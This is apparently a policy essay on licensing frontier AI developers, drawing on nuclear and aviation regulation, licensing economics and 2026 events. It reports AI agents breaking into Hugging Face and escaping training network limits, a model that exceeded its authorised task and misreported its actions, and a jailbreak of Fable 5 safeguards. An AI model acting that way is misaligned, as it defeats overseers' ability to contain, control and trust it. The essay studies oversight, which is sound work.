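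The argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm is already failing in some areas. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A safety case for such a model would have to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm, both of which are much harder to prove than a lack of ability.

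### Grading companies from the public record

No regulator has yet put a frontier developer through an examination like ONR's. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some idea of how far an examiner could get with mostly public evidence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, test results, news reports and a survey sent to all nine, which five answered.

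The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and were free to weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
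|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The governance grades come closest to testing organisational safety capacity. They cover each company's legal structure, whistleblower protections and how freely employees can raise concerns. The existential safety grades cover plans and research for controlling extremely capable systems, and no company earned more than a D+.

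The Index also covers who can stop a release. It recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it remained unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. Outsiders may never learn the answers to such questions, but a licensing examiner could settle them quickly by reading the committee's rules and interviewing its members.

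The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It has to assume that official statements are true, and it can't see how much companies spend on protecting their model weights. It also warns that the Index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the framework does not suit its approach. The French company releases models that anyone can download and change. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer prevents users from removing safeguards by further training. It doesn't explain why Mistral had published no full safety framework or why it ignored the survey.

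Some indicators also reflect the institute's own position. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still manage its current models well.

Averaging the grades is a bigger problem for licensing. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. ONR would not accept a well-written prospectus in place of an adequate emergency plan. A licence should set a minimum for each essential capability, because strength in one does not remove the danger of lacking another.

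### OpenAI's response to its own incidents

The experts graded OpenAI shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later. The company then stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, including how it monitors agents and isolates its test environments.

Another agent escaped its limits on 20 September, when it found a gap in the network restrictions meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

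OpenAI's monitoring had improved, since it now detected a problem in minutes instead of a week, but its containment had failed again. An examiner would also want to know what happened between the alert and the shutdown. If the person on duty lacked the authority to stop the run, the company could correct that with a simple rule. If nobody understood the alert, it would need better training or more staff.

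OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The Index had urged the company to assess such risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. The evaluation resembles an ONR hold point, except that OpenAI both supplies the evidence and decides whether it is good enough.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

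On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

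GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. The next day, at its annual developer conference, the company launched an updated version of a different, much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

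This is good evidence of safety capacity. OpenAI's staff found a fault that better performance had partly hidden, their warning reached people who could act on it, and the company gave up a planned release just before an important event. A test of technical skill or finances would not have shown any of this.

The decision was probably easier than some a frontier developer may face. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. It had another model ready to launch, too. The published accounts don't show who made the decision or whether the chief executive could have reversed it. An examiner could learn more from a case where the safety staff objected to a model that customers would have liked.

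### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on monitoring its models. In a statement quoted by The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

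The researchers published a letter to OpenAI on 8 October. They worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety, and that the company might use the case to abandon its promise to host outside assessors. Balesni said that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports Korbak as saying that OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a non-profit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

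OpenAI rejected this explanation. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company also said it tolerates good-faith mistakes. OpenAI promised to keep working with independent safety organisations and to give outside assessors a place inside the company. By December it had announced at least some form of this arrangement, according to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

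The public record doesn't show which account is right. A frontier developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. The dismissals may be a sign of sound security if the researchers seriously broke reasonable rules. But if OpenAI punished them for speaking frankly to an outside investigator, it has discouraged the people most likely to notice future problems.

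There is also evidence that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism. On 11 September Korbak wrote publicly about being unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the researchers' claim that nearly 400 employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. But the dismissals, whatever the real reason for them, may have made employees who spoke freely in September more cautious by October.

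A regulator with ONR's powers could look beyond press statements by reading the investigation file, interviewing both sides and comparing the case with how OpenAI treated other employees who had broken the same rules. It would also treat the loss of three monitoring specialists as an organisational change, and ask whether OpenAI had assessed the effect on safety beforehand and who had taken over their work.

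## How well an entry test separates safe from unsafe applicants

Even a thorough examiner will sometimes license a company that should have failed. The value of an entry test depends on how often this happens and on how many unsafe companies apply.

### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose that an applicant is adequate if it has enough safety capacity for the work, whether or not the examiner can see it. Let *a* be the share of applicants that are adequate, *p* the share of adequate applicants that pass, and *q* the share of inadequate applicants that pass. Then:

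share of licensees that are adequate = (*a* × *p*) ÷ (*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*)

If ten companies apply, only four are adequate, and 95% of each group passes, the regulator can expect to license 3.8 adequate companies and 5.7 inadequate ones. Only 40% of licensees would be adequate, the same share as among applicants. The table compares this test with two better ones. Its last column assumes that each inadequate licensee has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and that adequate licensees never cause one.

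| Adequate / inadequate applicants that pass | Expected inadequate licensees | Share of licensees that are adequate | Chance that no inadequate applicant passes | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 95% | 5.7 | 40% | Almost zero | 25% |
| 90% / 50% | 3.0 | 55% | 2% | 14% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.6 | 86% | 53% | 3% |

The share of licensees who are adequate depends on the ratio between the pass rates of adequate and inadequate applicants, and on the mix of applicants. A hard test is therefore not necessarily a good one. If only 20% of each group passed, 40% of licensees would be adequate, the same share as among applicants. If only one applicant in ten were adequate, half the licensees would be inadequate even with a test that passed 90% of adequate applicants and 10% of inadequate ones.

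A real regulator would not know these pass rates, because the companies it refuses cannot show how they would have behaved with a licence, and the AI developers it licenses may take years to reveal a serious weakness. It could estimate how often bad applications pass by giving its examiners mock applications with known defects. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need the examiners to review about 300 such applications and miss none.

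### When one false pass could be catastrophic

The 90/10 test would work well for an energy regulator, because most licensees would be sound and any bad supplier that passed would do limited damage. For an AI regulator, the average quality of licensees matters less than whether any dangerous company gets a license. If the results are independent, the chance that all six inadequate applicants fail the test is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of at least one false pass. To cut this to 5%, the examiners would have to fail more than 99% of inadequate applicants.

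A regulator could come closer to keeping out every inadequate company by raising the pass mark. If 60% of adequate applicants and 1% of inadequate ones pass the stricter test, the chance of keeping out all six inadequate companies rises to 94%, but the regulator turns away an average of 1.6 adequate companies instead of 0.4. The stricter test may be worthwhile if the worst outcome is a catastrophe rather than a bankrupt electricity supplier, although the public would lose whatever the rejected companies might have built.

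Repeat attempts weaken the test, and Ofgem and ONR both allow them. If each inadequate company had three independent attempts at the 90/10 test, 27% of them would pass, and the chance of keeping out all six would fall to 15%. Ofgem's rule that a new application must deal with the reasons for refusal is therefore important, because without it a company could keep reapplying without fixing those problems.

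The applicants' results may not be independent. If all six inadequate applicants had the same weakness, and the examiners had a 10% chance of overlooking it, there would be a 90% chance that none passed and a 10% chance that all six did. The average number of false passes would still be 0.6, but the worst case would resemble the British energy market in 2021, when many suppliers had taken the same risk.

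An imperfect test can still be well worth having. In the example, the 90/10 test cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from about 25% to 3%. Officials could lose much of that gain if they relaxed other safeguards because every developer had a licence.

### Testing companies that are all able

Most established AI developers would pass a test of general ability whether or not their safety practices were good, so its results would be close to those of the 95/95 test.

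The same test is more useful when the applicants are more varied. Suppose that three of the six inadequate companies are able but careless, and the other three are unprepared. If 95% of the able companies pass, careless or not, and only 10% of the unprepared ones do, the share of licensees that are adequate rises from 40% to 55%. All of this improvement comes from keeping out unprepared companies, because 95% of the careless ones still get in.

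An entry test can help even if its score tracks safety only weakly. Suppose 40% of applicants have adequate safety capacity, and an examiner's score has a correlation of 0.4 with a company's true capacity. That figure may be optimistic, given the modest correlations in the study of safety culture at American nuclear plants. If both follow a bell curve and the regulator licenses the top half of applicants, about 66% of the adequate companies pass and 39% of the inadequate ones. The share of adequate companies would then rise from 40% of applicants to 53% of licensees. A cheap test that achieved this would be worth running, but nobody should rely on it alone.

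### Minimum standards and hidden quality

Economists have mostly studied licensing in professions such as medicine, where customers struggle to judge quality. Hayne Leland modeled such a market in an influential paper, *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), which the blog Healthcare Economist explains. In his model, patients cannot tell good doctors from bad, so all doctors charge the same price, which reflects their average quality. The best doctors leave for better-paid work, which lowers the average.

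In the simplest version, doctors' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only doctors below 0.6 stay in the market, their average quality is 0.3. A licence that excludes everyone below 0.2 removes a third of these doctors and raises the average to 0.4. Patients will then pay a higher price, which may bring back some better doctors.

Leland concluded that a minimum standard increases total welfare in some markets. It helps most where customers care a great deal about quality and would not buy much less at a higher price, and better quality is cheap to provide. Leland also expected a profession that sets its own standard to set it too high, which is a reason not to let leading AI developers write the examination for their future competitors.

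Some of these results depend on the assumption that better sellers give up more by staying in the market. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality is a general problem but changed that assumption. If better sellers give up less, the market doesn't generally supply too little quality, and licensing isn't always desirable.

The evidence from licensed occupations is mixed. Cox and Foster, also writing for the commission, found that many licensing restrictions did not appear to improve quality. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some American states license and others don't. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which suggests that they thought it was better, but the extra amount they were willing to pay covered only 80% of the rise in prices. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers gained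 from the occupation by about 12%.

The economist Jonathan Berk argues that prices already fall when a market contains charlatans, so a rule that drives them out reduces competition and can leave customers worse off (quoted in Stanford GSB, 2018). This is a reasonable objection to licensing financial advisers, whose clients choose and pay them. It is much weaker for frontier AI, because many victims of a catastrophe would never have been the developer's customers and so would have received no discount for the risk.

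Leland's model supports a minimum standard in principle, but it assumes that the regulator can measure quality exactly. In the model, nobody below the standard gets a licence, so *q* is zero. An AI regulator would measure quality far less accurately.

### Hidden ability and later effort

The doctors in Leland's model have a fixed ability that patients can't see, a problem economists call adverse selection. An entry test can address it because the ability already exists on the day of the test. But an examiner can't observe how much care a company will take after it gets its licence, which is a problem of moral hazard.

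An entry rule can indirectly affect how much effort people put into their work once licensed. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a licence as a required investment in skill. Well-trained people find good work easier to do, so they have less reason to do poor work. Shapiro found that the requirement can raise total welfare if customers cannot see how much sellers have invested. If customers can see this, the requirement makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because customers who want a well-trained seller can already choose one.

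For AI, this supports requiring investments that outsiders can't easily check, such as monitoring software and secure test environments. Customers can already see that a developer employs famous researchers. A company that built a good monitoring system to win its licence could keep it running fairly cheaply afterwards. But its managers would still have to act on the alerts, and the system wouldn't reduce the cost of delaying a release.

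### Gaming the test

An inadequate company may find it cheaper to prepare for the test than to become safer. It can pay consultants to write its plans, coach its managers for their interviews, or hire respected specialists who leave once it has the licence. An adequate company can use the same methods, but it would probably have passed anyway, so gaming mostly raises *q*. If coaching raised the pass rate of inadequate applicants in the 90/10 test from 10% to 30%, the share of adequate licensees would fall from 86% to 67%, and the chance of rejecting all six inadequate companies would fall from 53% to 12%.

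A good test requires something that an unsafe company finds much harder to produce than a safe one. A rehearsal with a planted fault meets this standard better than a written risk plan, but examiners would need new faults for each applicant, since people who had taken the test could tell others what to expect.

### New airlines in the 1990s

Evidence comes from two entry tests in American aviation, the Department of Transportation's fitness test and the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety test. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, studied what happened to the applicants.

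According to GAO's *Certification of New Airlines* (1996), 180 companies applied between January 1990 and July 1995. Half of them began flying. Another 47 withdrew or had their applications dismissed or refused by the Department of Transportation, and ten were still waiting for a decision. The remaining 33 had provisional approval but were not flying, mainly because they hadn't raised enough money. Officials said that most of the companies that dropped out had the same difficulty. The process kept many applicants out, but it seems to have largely tested whether they could find investors.

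One airline's application shows the advantage of a practical task. The department had decided that the company's key staff had the necessary technical knowledge, but when FAA inspectors asked for the airline's manuals, they found that the staff couldn't write them. Even after extensive help, the company submitted instructions for replacing propellers, although it planned to fly only DC-9 jets. The FAA spent about 1,800 staff hours on the application before giving up. Inspectors told GAO that they had often spent a lot of time helping applicants with these documents, so some airlines may have passed partly because of the inspectors' expertise.

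On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet plane crashed, killing all 110 people on board. The airline had passed both tests and begun flying less than three years earlier. That October, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared 79 airlines in their first five years with 203 older ones, using records from 1990 to 1994. It counted accidents (defined as in Rose's study), less serious incidents such as engine malfunctions, and enforcement actions, which range from warning letters to the loss of a certificate.

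| Events per 100,000 departures | All airlines: new / established | Large aircraft: new / established | Commuter airlines: new / established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 0.60 / 0.36 | 1.35 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Incidents | 8.1 / 5.4 | 11.5 / 5.1 | 7.6 / 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions | About 15 / 7.3 | 64.3 / 7.8 | 7.0 / 6.2 |

The new airlines' high accident rates rest on only 13 accidents, four of them at airlines with large aircraft. At the established airlines' rate, the new ones would have had about eight. Even at that rate, chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in 20. The FAA and its parent department objected to the small numbers, and GAO agreed that readers should treat the rates with caution.

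The incident figures are stronger. New airlines had 176 incidents, but would have had about 116 at the established airlines' rate. The enforcement figures partly reflect closer attention, because the FAA inspected new airlines with large aircraft about three times as often per departure. Even so, new airlines had about two and a half times as many enforcement actions per inspection.

The timing of the incidents matters most for an entry test. New commuter airlines had about the same incident rate as established ones in their first year, but by the third year their rate was twice as high. Among new airlines with large aircraft, the rate more than tripled between the first and second years. Airlines that lacked basic skills should have had trouble immediately, so this pattern fits a problem that developed after entry better than an undetected lack of skill at entry. FAA officials suspected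 that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. GAO did not test this explanation, and its figures for different years cover partly different groups of airlines.

ValuJet grew from two aircraft in October 1993 to 47 about two years later. In October 1994 the FAA found 35 violations, including more than 140 flights by a plane with a leaking hydraulic line. The original test had examined a company about to operate two planes, so even careful examiners could not have observed how its managers would run a fleet more than 20 times as large.

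The study cannot show how much the entry test improved safety, because the applicants that failed never flew. The comparison also favours older airlines, since many of the weaker companies that started alongside them had probably closed. The new airlines' safety records varied. More than half had no incidents, though some had made very few flights. Of the 29 that used large aircraft, ten accounted for about three-quarters of the group's enforcement actions.

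Air taxi operators didn't have to take the fitness test, so their record gives a rough idea of what the test might prevent. In 1992 GAO reviewed a small number of these operators that had lost their certificates and found that financial distress and a poor attitude to the rules had contributed to safety violations at some of them. The fitness test checks for both problems, so it might have kept some of these operators out. The review does not show how many safe operators the test would also have excluded.

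Entry testing can also take staff away from checking licensees' later safety efforts. In 1987, GAO reported that the FAA had cut its inspection force after airline deregulation and had prioritized certifying new airlines over regularly inspecting existing ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Inexperience cannot explain the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had been making versions of the 737 for half a century when the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board.

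The aircraft's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Most pilots had not known the system existed.

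Some people at Boeing saw the danger before the crashes. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing was not legally required to give the FAA this result, and did not. In 2016 an employee had also raised concerns internally about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but Boeing didn't change the design enough to prevent the crashes.

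Boeing therefore had the technical skill to find the fault, and an examiner who tested its engineers' knowledge would have had little reason to fail the company. According to the committee's staff, managers were under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, stay on schedule and limit costs.

The case also shows how an applicant can game product approval. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid tougher certification requirements and more pilot training. An employee whom Boeing had appointed to act on the FAA's behalf agreed. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

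In a November 2016 survey of those employees, 97% of respondents said they knew how to report undue pressure, and 90% felt comfortable raising it with their managers. But 39% said they had experienced such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing could have put the first two figures in a licence application and left out the other two.

The repair company that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Indonesian aircraft also had an FAA certificate, which the agency revoked in October 2019. Investigators found that the company had failed to keep proper repair records for more than nine years. It also could not show that it had the tools and trained staff to repair all the parts on its approved list. Competence-based licences ordinarily require these things, but the company had kept its certificate throughout that time.

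The 737 MAX is a single case, famous because it went so badly, so it can't show how often expert manufacturers fail. An inexperienced company might well have built a worse aircraft. Critics also questioned the two airlines' maintenance and pilot training, although the committee's staff blamed mainly Boeing and the FAA. Boeing had entered the industry generations earlier and the FAA was approving a new model, so the case is not direct evidence about entry tests. But it is strong evidence that expertise and a long record do not guarantee safe decisions under commercial pressure.

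In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production of the model to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines, Fortune (2025) reported.

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the agency and the company issued some of these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months it had found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July it returned the task to Boeing. This tested Boeing's inspectors much better than a review of their qualifications would have, because it compared their results with the regulator's own. An AI regulator could use the same method for common faults, by having its staff and the developer's evaluators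 take turns testing new versions of a model, but catastrophes are too rare to compare this way.

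## Supervising, renewing and withdrawing a licence

Incident rates at new American airlines rose after their first year of flying, when they had already passed the entry test. A regulator can catch that kind of decline in safety only if its powers last as long as the licence.

Inspectors use visits, records and interviews to check whether a company is meeting its licence conditions. The regulator can require its approval for certain appointments, such as a new head of safety. Under change control, a company must report or get permission for any major change that could affect safety. Some licences also expire after a fixed term, and the company must then show again that it qualifies. If something goes wrong, the regulator can suspend the licence, which stops the work temporarily, or revoke it.

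### A developer that loses half its safety staff

Suppose a developer receives its licence in January, when 60 people work on its evaluations, safeguards and monitoring. In early April, 30 of them leave for a competitor. The company plans to begin a three-month training run at the start of June, using ten times as much computation as any of its previous runs.

| Type of licence | What triggers a review | When the regulator looks |
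|---|---|---|
| Entry-only | Neither event | Perhaps never, unless somebody complains or there is an accident |
| Annual | Only the renewal date | The following January, four months after the run ends |
| With change control | Both events | In April for the staff, and before June for the run |

An annual licence could do better if its renewal happened to fall at the right time. If renewal were equally likely in any month, there would be a 2 in 12 chance that it fell between the departures and the start of the run, and a 5 in 12 chance that it fell between the departures and the end of the run. Otherwise the company would train its largest model under a licence it had earned with a team that no longer existed.

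Change control works only if the licence conditions define well which changes trigger it. The developer could list its safety posts when it gets the licence, as nuclear operators do, and report within ten days if more than a tenth of them fall vacant. The regulator should count vacancies against that original list. A company that lost 9% of its remaining safety staff every quarter would never cross a 10% limit on quarterly losses, but after a year it would have lost 31% of the safety staff it started with. The conditions could also require the developer to get permission for any training run more than three times as large as the biggest one the regulator has reviewed.

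A company can ask permission before it cuts jobs, but not before people resign. For resignations, the useful licence condition is that the company must pause any work that depended on those people until someone competent has taken over.

### Whether the regulator could judge the answers

Inspectors could find out within days which posts were empty, who had taken over the work, how much computing power the remaining team had, and whether unread monitoring alerts were piling up. If the entry test had included a rehearsal with planted faults, they could repeat it with new faults of similar difficulty. If a team found 18 of 20 faults in January and only 11 of 20 in May, the drop would be hard to attribute to chance.

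The developer might answer that it had already replaced everyone. This can happen quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launching its Fable 5 model, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. The regulator would have to check whether the newcomers could do the work. The developer might also argue that AI agents now did much of the 30 people's work, and a second rehearsal would test that claim too.

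The regulator would find it much harder to decide whether the team was good enough for a model trained with ten times the computation, because that model would not exist yet. It could avoid part of this problem by letting the training run begin and making the developer stop at agreed points for evaluations, much as ONR sets hold points during reactor construction. Officials would then have results from a partly trained model, which are better evidence than a staffing plan. These evaluations could still miss abilities that appear only in post-training.

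### Who would do the supervising

The American body closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives.

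Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported a slightly larger operating budget for the American centre, $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million for the tasks in President Trump's AI action plan. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, $10 million would last a little over two hours and $80 million about 18 hours. A supervisor doesn't train frontier models, so it can manage with far less money, but it has to recruit from the same small group of experts as developers do. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

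The American centre also lacks stable leadership. AP reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that a successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since also been its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, and this worry is justified while the centre publishes nothing that outsiders could check.

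A government could instead rely on private assessors, such as the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), compares the two approaches. Government testers can use classified information more easily, and it is clear who is responsible for the decision. But agencies can take years over work that developers need within months, and a president could use approval decisions against companies he dislikes. Private assessors might work faster and be less exposed to politics, but the companies they assess would pay their fees.

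Sexton adds that the FRONTIER Act would not fully keep politics out, because only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after an assessor's warning. The bill also gives nobody the job of deciding before release whether to block a model.

In the staffing case, a private firm could run the rehearsal, count the vacancies and check the training plans. The government would do better to choose the firm itself and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that no developer could pick a lenient assessor. The government would still need its own experts to tell a good assessment from a poor one. An agency without them would have the same weakness as a nuclear operator that has outsourced all its knowledge. Sexton wants Congress to give the American centre at least $100 million a year whichever approach it chooses.

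### How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted. The administration pulled an executive order at the last minute that had been planned for 21 May. Before issuing the order, it cut the period for examining new models from 90 days to 30.

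President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause provides that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

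On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

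The government was using export controls, which can reach domestic users because the rules define "export" broadly. The legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that showing a controlled item to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. The rules generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restrictions, so the government would have trouble using them against a developer that had already released its weights.

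Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the concern was that such a method could give Fable's users the capabilities of Mythos.

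Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the government's letter had not explained the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the technique was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts it.

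### How the restrictions ended and what followed

On 26 June the Department of Commerce let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

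As conditions of the approval, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with officials on security procedures for future models, and report malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to bring back licensing requirements if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The department does not appear to have used that right.

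OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. It released the model generally in early July, after what press reports described as a green light from the administration. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive".

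The administration finished the voluntary framework required by the June order in time for the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished.

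Later that month, Trump and six AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: each company monitors its models, empowers an internal team to check the controls, works with an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. These layers resemble parts of an organisational safety test, but the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, and no authority can refuse permission to a company that neglects them.

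The administration's actions have drawn criticism from both left and right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after June no developer could treat a government request as truly voluntary. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly favour political allies when choosing who gets early access to a model. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes formal approval of AI models but says secret, informal approval may be worse, because companies have no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

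In the administration's defence, it faced a possible security problem with no agreed way to rate its severity and no procedure set out in law. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that trying to set rules was right in the circumstances, although the country should never have reached that point. An urgent threat may justify acting first and explaining later, but five months on the government has published neither its evidence nor its framework, which is hard to justify by urgency.

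These measures controlled particular models and did not test whether any developer was competent. The government made no public assessment of Anthropic's staff, finances or internal authority before restricting Fable, or of OpenAI's before the general release of GPT-5.6. The June letter to Anthropic came closest to such a test because it relied on promises about how the company would behave. But Commerce lifted the controls based on a repaired safeguard and a list of commitments, without announcing any examination of whether the company could keep them.

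### Whether a regulator would really withdraw a licence

The June order showed that a government can withdraw a widely available model very quickly. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Revoking the company's whole licence would have been far more disruptive, because hospitals, banks, software companies and government offices might have lost tools they use every day.

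If a company believes that the regulator would never accept this disruption, the threat of revocation will not influence it much. Its expected penalty for breaking a condition is:

expected penalty = chance that the regulator imposes the penalty × cost to the company

Suppose a developer could gain $3 billion by starting a training run without permission. Losing its licence would cost it $500 billion, but it thinks the chance of that is only 0.5%, so the expected penalty is $2.5 billion, which is less than the gain. If it instead expects a 50% chance of a three-month ban on new training runs, which would cost it $10 billion, the expected penalty is $5 billion and it has reason to comply.

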